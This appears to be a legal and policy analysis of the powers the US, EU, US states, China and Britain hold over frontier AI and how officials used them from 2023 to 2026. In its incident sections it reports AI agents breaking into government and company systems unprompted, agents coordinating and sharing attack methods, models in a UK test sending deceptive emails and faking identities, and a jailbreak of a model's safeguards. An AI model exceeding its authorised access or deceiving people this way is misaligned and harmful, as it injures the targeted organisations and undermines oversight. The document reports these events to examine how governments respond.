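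To include elections in the model, suppose an official cares only about the next election, and half of the possible crises would come after it. L then falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold rises from 43 to 67 per cent. On the earlier assumption that each week's news doubles the odds of a real crisis, this adds about ten days of delay. Omission bias probably matters less. Psychologists' effect sizes can't be converted into units of F, but even a 50 per cent increase in F would raise the threshold only from 43 to 50 per cent, adding about three days.

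Agarwal and colleagues' design has an advantage over the others. Both supervisors examined the same bank, so p, the chance that the danger is real, was roughly the same for each. Differences in their conduct therefore reflect the supervisors rather than the bank. In the election studies, leaders may also have disagreed about how serious the threat was.

### What these methods cannot reach

Statistical methods need many similar decisions, and emergencies rarely provide them. The COVID-19 studies cover many countries but only one pandemic. Governments also copied one another, so if ten of them adopted the same lockdown within a week, the data contain ten observations but perhaps only one independent decision. Studies of routine decisions have a different problem. Officials have practised these decisions, so the studies probably understate how much inexperience slows a government down.

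The data also don't show why officials acted as they did. A leader who loosens restrictions before an election may be afraid of losing, or may sincerely think that a government should do what its voters want, and an index of strictness would look the same in either case. A regulator that postponed a takeover until after an election could even have been right to wait, if a bank run during the campaign would have done more damage than the delay. None of the election studies here measures whether the delay made the outcome worse, although the Georgian estimate of deaths comes closest.

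Powers that governments rarely use are the hardest to study. Since 2008 the Federal Reserve has used its emergency lending power, section 13(3), in the crises of 2008, 2020 and 2023. The first two came in presidential election years, and both times the Fed lent on a huge scale before the vote. The studies of bank closures would lead us to expect the opposite, but a loan pleases the firm that receives it and a closure does not. Three cases are too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of the election from the effect of the kind of power.

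## The legal powers governments hold over frontier AI

Lawyers disagree about whether existing statutes fit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. Congress wrote most of these statutes for arms production, foreign trade or fraud. In 1941 and 2020, by contrast, the president had statutes that fitted the crisis, and people argued about why he delayed using them.

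The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is the broadest survey of the American statutes. It examines whether existing laws would let the government track and license AI hardware and the training and release of models. It concludes that a complete system would need new legislation, but that several existing laws could support parts of one. The Institute wrote it while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statutes behind it remain.

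Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) is more sceptical, and doubts that the president can make companies submit their models for testing before release. Trump's AI order of June 2026 did not claim that power. It set up voluntary testing and, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), invoked no statute. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

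### Demanding information

The Defense Production Act gives the US government its clearest power to make AI companies answer questions. Biden's executive order on AI used it to require reports on training runs, who held model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The Institute thinks section 705, the act's information-gathering power, is broad enough for this and calls the main public objections legally dubious. It concedes that the order was unusual because it required reports indefinitely, while earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time.

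In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden's order went beyond the Defense Production Act (DPA). Section 705 covers information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act, which Mehra reads as a law about securing supplies for national defence. Past presidents used it for minerals, pipelines and vaccines. Biden's order also asked for information to help deal with bias, disinformation and job losses.

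Mehra's argument is persuasive for job losses, which have little to do with defence supply, but weaker for hacking. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and its definition of infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems. A demand to know whether a model can break into a power company's computers fits those definitions well. Mehra also objects to using the act against speculative future threats, but the definition of national defence covers emergency preparedness, which concerns events that have not happened yet.

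Ball and Frazier make a narrower objection, that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit any part of the DPA. The legal risk of a section 705 demand therefore depends on what officials ask for. They could probably obtain test results that a company already has. Ordering it to run new tests would stretch section 705, which is a power to collect reports, and ordering it to hand over the model would stretch it further. Section 705 does not let the government delay a release, whatever officials learn.

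Section 705 is also temporary, and the government will lose it if Congress lets the DPA lapse on 11 December 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few provisions have no expiry date, including the one on voluntary agreements among competitors. The Institute suggests that AI companies could use such agreements to share safety research, or even to agree how fast to increase the size of training runs. But this works only if the companies want to agree.

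### Commanding an AI company

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) plainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' for a product that a company already sells. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers what else it allows. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

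The legal answer depends on whether Claude without those terms is a different product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply. The government could argue that it wants the same model on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the allocation power, which covers services "upon such conditions" as the president finds necessary, arguably favours the government.

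An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute, but courts might still hesitate to make a company build something it objects to.

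Title I is poorly suited to preventing the development of a dangerous AI model. The Institute describes two ways officials could try. They could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order a company to do other work before it developed such a model. The Institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. Officials have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although the 2020 limits on mask exports relied on it. A judge would probably require clearer wording before interpreting a law about production as a power to stop it.

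Under Title III, the government can offer companies money. In October, for example, the Energy Department (2026) announced a plan for up to $150 million for oil refineries. The government could also fund computing facilities this way and attach safety conditions, but companies could decline the money.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its power over AI chips is well established. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a rule. It sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China and Russia. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the bureau increasingly uses such letters.

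On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter of this kind. It required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as routine but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

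Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Cremean (2026) finds that economic considerations restrain this power. The second was a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the fear of Chinese hackers, but it is an odd basis for a rule that also covered Canadian civilians.

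The main dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its answers and access to it separately. Controls on weights are the easiest to defend because the weights are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a regulated hacking tool. Access to the running model is the hardest to treat as an export, and the letter covered all such access.

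Much of the evidence weighs against the government's treating remote access to an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued opinions that remote use of software, without a transfer of code or technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. The government may reply that access can transfer technology, because foreign rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this reply, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner as an export.

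The letter therefore probably went too far, but a company could still have struggled to overturn it in court. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the law that courts normally use to review agencies, so challengers mostly have to argue that officials exceeded their authority or broke the Constitution. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) also warns that judges give the government leeway on national security. An Anthropic customer sued in June, but Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so the courts may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

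Export law generally does not cover published software, so a company that posts its weights for anyone to download may escape it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can count. The government also cannot use export law to restrict an American using an American model at home, except when, as in June, the company cannot tell its American users from its foreign ones.

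### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency that arises wholly or largely abroad. The Institute suggests he might use the act to require American companies to pass safety evaluations before selling access to their models overseas. In his order, Biden used it to try to make cloud computing companies identify foreign customers.

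IEEPA exempts "informational materials" to protect the free flow of ideas. According to the Harvard Law Review, AI models and their answers arguably qualify, which would make the act a weaker basis for the June letter than export law. Supporters of a broad reading of the act's powers can point out that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Rozenshtein treats the ruling as a warning about the DPA too, since the major questions doctrine makes courts reluctant to read vast powers into unclear wording. That may overstate the ruling's reach, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The others reached the same result by ordinary reading. The case was also about taxing imports, whereas IEEPA expressly allows the president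 to prohibit transactions, so a ban on selling a model to foreign customers would be easier to defend than the tariffs were. The ruling does not help a president who wants to control an American company that trains a model in Texas for American users, because that involves no foreign interest.

In an emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit radio-frequency energy. The Institute notes that the wording might cover the computers in a data centre, but doubts that a president will try to use it that way. Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject such a use.

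### Federal contracts

The government has much more freedom as a customer. Under the Procurement Act, the president can put conditions in federal contracts if they are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute thinks a clause requiring safety review before release would probably survive in court, and that a clause forbidding contractors to deal with companies that refused review might too. That seems optimistic for the second clause, because courts blocked Biden's attempt to use the same act to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A company can also avoid these conditions by giving up federal business.

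Supply-chain rules let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Congress wrote the main one to guard against sabotage by an adversary. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. Some lawyers had predicted that it would quickly fail in court, but it was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International. These rules can block a company's military sales, but they do not let officials require a test.

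### Consumer protection and computer crime

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits, so the FTC can act before the injury occurs. In earlier cases about careless data security, it obtained settlements that required better practices and outside audits. In some cases, it made companies delete models trained on illegally obtained data. The Institute sees these cases as a possible template for AI safety. But each case takes months or years, and the FTC has little experience with dangers such as weapons development.

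Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is probably more useful at short notice. It lets the FTC demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The FTC would keep this power if the Defense Production Act lapsed, although it might have to explain how questions about hacking relate to commerce.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers, but prosecutors have to prove a person's intent. An AI agent is not a person in law, so if one breaks into another company's network while doing an ordinary task, its developer can say that nobody intended it. That defence weakens with each break-in, because a company that keeps running the agent will find it harder to say the next one was a surprise. Investigators can use warrants and subpoenas to obtain records, and victims can sue for damages and a court order, but like prosecution,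 these steps come after a break-in.

### Testing one model and stopping another

Suppose a company plans to release a model next month that may help attackers break into power companies, and a rival is halfway through training a larger one. The president wants the first model tested before release and the rival's training run stopped.

| Law | Require a safety test before release | Stop a training run |
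|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Can probably demand existing results, but cannot delay the release | No |
| DPA, Title I | Very doubtful | Might delay it by taking the computing capacity; doubtful |
| Export controls | Could make foreign access depend on a test; disputed | Might bar foreign staff from the work; disputed |
| IEEPA | Foreign sales only; disputed | Plausible if a foreign customer is renting American computers |
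| Contract terms | Yes, if the company accepts them | Only if the company accepts them |
| FTC law | Only case by case, and slowly | Very unlikely |
| Computer-crime law | No | Only by seizing computers linked to a crime |

The president's easiest course is to ask the company to let the government test its model. The leading companies already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models voluntarily, and Ball and Frazier propose making two or three weeks of testing standard. If the company refused, officials could use section 705 to demand its own test results, and courts would probably uphold the demand. They could also send the company an export letter and offer a licence in return for a test. The company might sue, or it might verify its customers' nationality and release the model only to Americans.

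Almost certainly, therefore, no federal statute expressly lets the president require a safety test before a domestic release. The Institute, which is the most hopeful about existing law, agrees with the sceptics on this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also agrees, and argues that the administration is licensing models in practice without authority from Congress.

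The president has even less power over the training run. Officials could place a rated order for the data centre's computing capacity, which would take priority over the run, but they would need a real defence use for the machines. A judge would probably see through an order meant only to stop the run. Export controls would not stop it if American citizens could finish the work. A president willing to lose in court might still stop the run for a while, as Truman held the steel mills, but Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes temporarily block such actions within days.

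Free speech law would limit new statutes as well as old ones. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the open release of models, or online access to them, would be a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens, which courts seldom allow. They think weights themselves are probably not protected speech, and the Institute gives as a reason that weights instruct a computer and people cannot read them.

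Lawmakers also seem to think that the president lacks the power to stop dangerous AI. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

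An American president who never asks AI companies for their test results can therefore be guilty of executive underreach, because he has had the power to ask, except during the DPA's lapse in late 2025. Congress is mainly responsible for the lack of compulsory testing and of a way to halt training. A president who knows about these gaps and does not ask Congress to fill them shares some of the blame, but he is not neglecting a power he has.

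### The European Union

The European Commission has the clearest power to act against a model that is already on the market. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the companies that supply general-purpose models, and evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a risk on a European scale. It can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

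AI companies' duties for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not the 2026 date for general-purpose models. So if the Commission did not fine an AI company before August 2026, that is not underreach. By early December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only about four months.

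The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the European Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission's power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so it could not stop an American company from training one in the United States.

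### California and New York

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report incidents, but the penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The EU reporting deadlines in the table come from a voluntary code of practice.

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | In force | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
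| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's definition of an incident leaves out some warning signs. A company's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone might not count. Neither state's law gives officials a general power to stop a release or a training run.

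The federal government has also tried to weaken such laws. In December 2025, after Republicans failed to get Congress to override state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). A president cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit could make state officials more hesitant to enforce one. That would add a new kind of legal doubt to those described earlier.

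### China and Britain

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can also order a service to stop. But the rules focus on political and social content, and they do not cover models that are not offered to the public in mainland China, including a dangerous model used only inside the company that built it.

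Britain relies mostly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no statutory power to demand access to them. A 2021 law lets ministers block a foreign takeover of an AI company on national security grounds. In an extreme case, they could use the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 to make emergency regulations that prohibit activities or allow property to be seized. The emergency would have to be happening or about to happen, so a worrying laboratory result would probably not be enough. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and they would lapse after thirty. Ministers did not use this power even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new statute.

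## How governments used those powers after AI warning signs, 2023–2026

American officials have used compulsory powers against AI companies at least three times since 2023. In two of those cases, officials issued the order within days, just after the company had refused something they wanted.

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from court papers, official statements and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Historians do not yet have the government's files, so the dates of the events are more certain than the motives behind them.

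### Biden's reporting order, 2023–2025

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. President Joe Biden first asked companies for promises. That month he and his vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In July the leading companies agreed, among other things, to test their models before release.

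On 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Biden turned to a mild form of compulsion. He used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to order companies to report on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, probably more than anyone had yet used. The Commerce Department tested a survey in 2024 and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

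Donald Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules, including this order, within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025. In May 2025 his Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind Biden's rule on AI exports, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. No new evidence had made AI models look safer, and the main change was that there was a new president.

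### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms limited military use of Claude at the time. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the wording.

Hegseth threatened either to cut the Pentagon's ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk", or to invoke the DPA to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A senior official said the act would let the military use Anthropic's tools "if they want to or not", Michigan Public reported. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky for the military and the second that the military could not do without it.

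Amodei refused on 26 February. TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* quotes him as saying that the label was "historically reserved for US adversaries" and that the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March, eight days after Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government did not carry out its threat to use the DPA.

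The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but a federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the label under the other law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

The final rulings also conflict. On 27 August Lin found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a danger (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

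On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The majority cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in a military operation already under way. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

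The law behind this second label requires the agency head to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The government's lawyer said the government had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

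The Pentagon complained that Claude had too many safeguards, so this case shows how fast the government can move against an AI company but is little evidence of how it responds to danger from AI.

### The order Trump did not sign

In April 2026, during that dispute, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos only to a small group of partners, including banks and big technology companies.

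The White House drafted an order for the government to examine such models before release. Several companies planned to send executives to the 21 May signing, but Trump cancelled it because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump cancelled after David Sacks became involved, though Trump was "also not keen". Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", was still advising the White House from outside. The account relies on unnamed sources, so it is safer to say that Sacks reinforced Trump's view than that he changed it.

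Trump signed a new version on 2 June without a ceremony, setting up a voluntary review that lasts up to 30 days. Axios' sources said Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary terms while others in the administration pushed to make testing mandatory. Sacks and another White House official also pressed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Axios describes the dropped version as stricter, but officials had called it voluntary too, and Newsday reported that it was unclear how much had changed. Trump's refusal to sign the earlier version may therefore have made less difference than it seemed to at the time.

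The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the official reasons, which are that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them and "not stifle them". The order told federal agencies to strengthen their own computer defences and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and fix software flaws. Sacks also objected to licensing because he feared regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

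Officials wrote the detailed framework over the next two months and briefed a handful of companies on it at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents from people who knew about it. The framework apparently covers only closed models, whose weights are not released, which excludes the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. A model must be "state-of-the-art" and a national-security risk to qualify, but nobody at the briefing clearly defined either term.

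Critics on opposite sides disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only the companies had read could not work. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". His phrase describes the government's conduct in June better than anything in Trump's order.

### Eighteen days of export controls

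Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department sent the export letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports the government's side, as given by an administration official. Another company had claimed that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round its safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, and the letter followed when Anthropic did not. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

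Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the danger was new. The company said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The method found a few minor flaws that the company said other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could also find. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Anthropic argued that hardly any company could release a new model under the government's standard. It added that the government should have a legal power to block unsafe releases, through an open process based on technical facts.

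Outsiders cannot tell whether the jailbreak justified the letter, but Mayer Brown found some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use such models.

Officials imposed the controls quickly partly because they consulted few people. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review.

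That may also explain why the letter was so blunt that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted those staff and a list of "trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, he did little to explain the original choice of export controls. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

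Also on 26 June, another AI developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners, and it had told officials who they were. The other company had received a similar request that month but went ahead and was given an order. No order against the developer that complied is publicly known.

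### A summer of break-ins

From July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Some models had reached the internet by accident. In August, OpenAI researchers reported that agents working on one set of tests had left notes for one another and shared partial attack methods.

In late September OpenAI said that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to break into an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Former officials had warned in August that government systems could face such intrusions.

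No federal penalty or binding order over these break-ins appears to have been made public by early December 2026. An inquiry could be under way, since investigators often work in secret. But the June order had told the attorney general to prioritise cases against individuals who use AI to break into computers, and a company whose agent breaks in on its own is a different kind of target. The president could also have demanded the companies' records under the DPA without accusing anyone of a crime.

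### 29 September

The day after DiMolfetta's report, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do, including whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways;
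- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, to which all of them report.

The accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. The auditors report to the company's own board. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

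Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Congress was not close to passing an AI law. Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found little consensus in Congress and reported that Trump opposed regulation.

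By 29 September, the main bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the parties had no agreement and that his committee could not act before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced legislation to require government testing of the most advanced models (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). On 29 September he tried to get round the deadlock by asking for the Senate's unanimous consent to pass an AI safety bill, but Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

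A single objection defeats such a request, so the episode shows that one powerful senator opposed the bill but not how the other 98 would have voted. Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign, which also gave him a reason to force the question in public five weeks before the election. Either way, Congress and a president who did not ask for a power to block unsafe models are responsible for the delay in creating one.

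### The warnings about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

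Three days earlier the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. British officials, whom the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery was real, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can fairly count this as a success. The companies reported an alarming finding to officials without being ordered to, and the agency responsible for sensitive networks issued its advice before the finding was public. But the companies had little to lose by reporting it, because the remedy has to be carried out by whoever runs old encryption. A company has much more to lose when the remedy is to postpone its own product.

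### Other governments

An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reported that the government was planning new measures. Only two of the five months since the breach count as official delay, and most of the other three are a reason to make companies report such incidents. Australia, like the United States, has so far responded mainly with statements, but its leaders talk of new rules rather than self-policing.

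Britain's warning came from a test that its own AI Security Institute ran in July. To test the hacking skills of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute gave them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute published the findings and began building new network controls and live monitoring for its own tests. It cannot give AI companies orders, so its quick admission of a mistake is poor evidence of how ministers would treat a company that made one.

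The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, too recently to judge how it uses them. Its first steps are also likely to be low-profile, such as requests for documents.

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

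These suits show that officials can act without a new AI law. They also concern a different kind of harm from the AI agent's attempt in September to enter an agency's website. In the suits, an attorney general can name a child or a grieving family, and most attorneys general have to win elections. Fewer voters would press for action on the agency's behalf.

### Testing the six explanations

The table applies the earlier measure of delay to the American record.

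| Warning or dispute | First binding order | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Biden's reporting order, October 2023 | 5 months |
| Anthropic refuses contract terms, 26 February 2026 | Pentagon orders Claude's removal, 6 March | 8 days |
| Another company reports a jailbreak, date not public | Export letter, 12 June 2026 | Probably days |
| AI agents enter outside systems, public from July 2026 | None public | Over 4 months, continuing |

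For the break-ins, the delay counted here is only the time that passed without the government demanding information, because no statute clearly lets the president order a safety test.

Legal doubt does not explain the voluntary approach well. In March the Pentagon used a label it had never publicly applied to an American company, and in June the Commerce Department treated online access as an export, contrary to three of its own published opinions. Requesting existing test results would have carried little legal risk by comparison. Gaps in the law explain why nobody has ordered a test before release, but officials who wanted that power would have asked Congress for it, and Trump opposed new rules.

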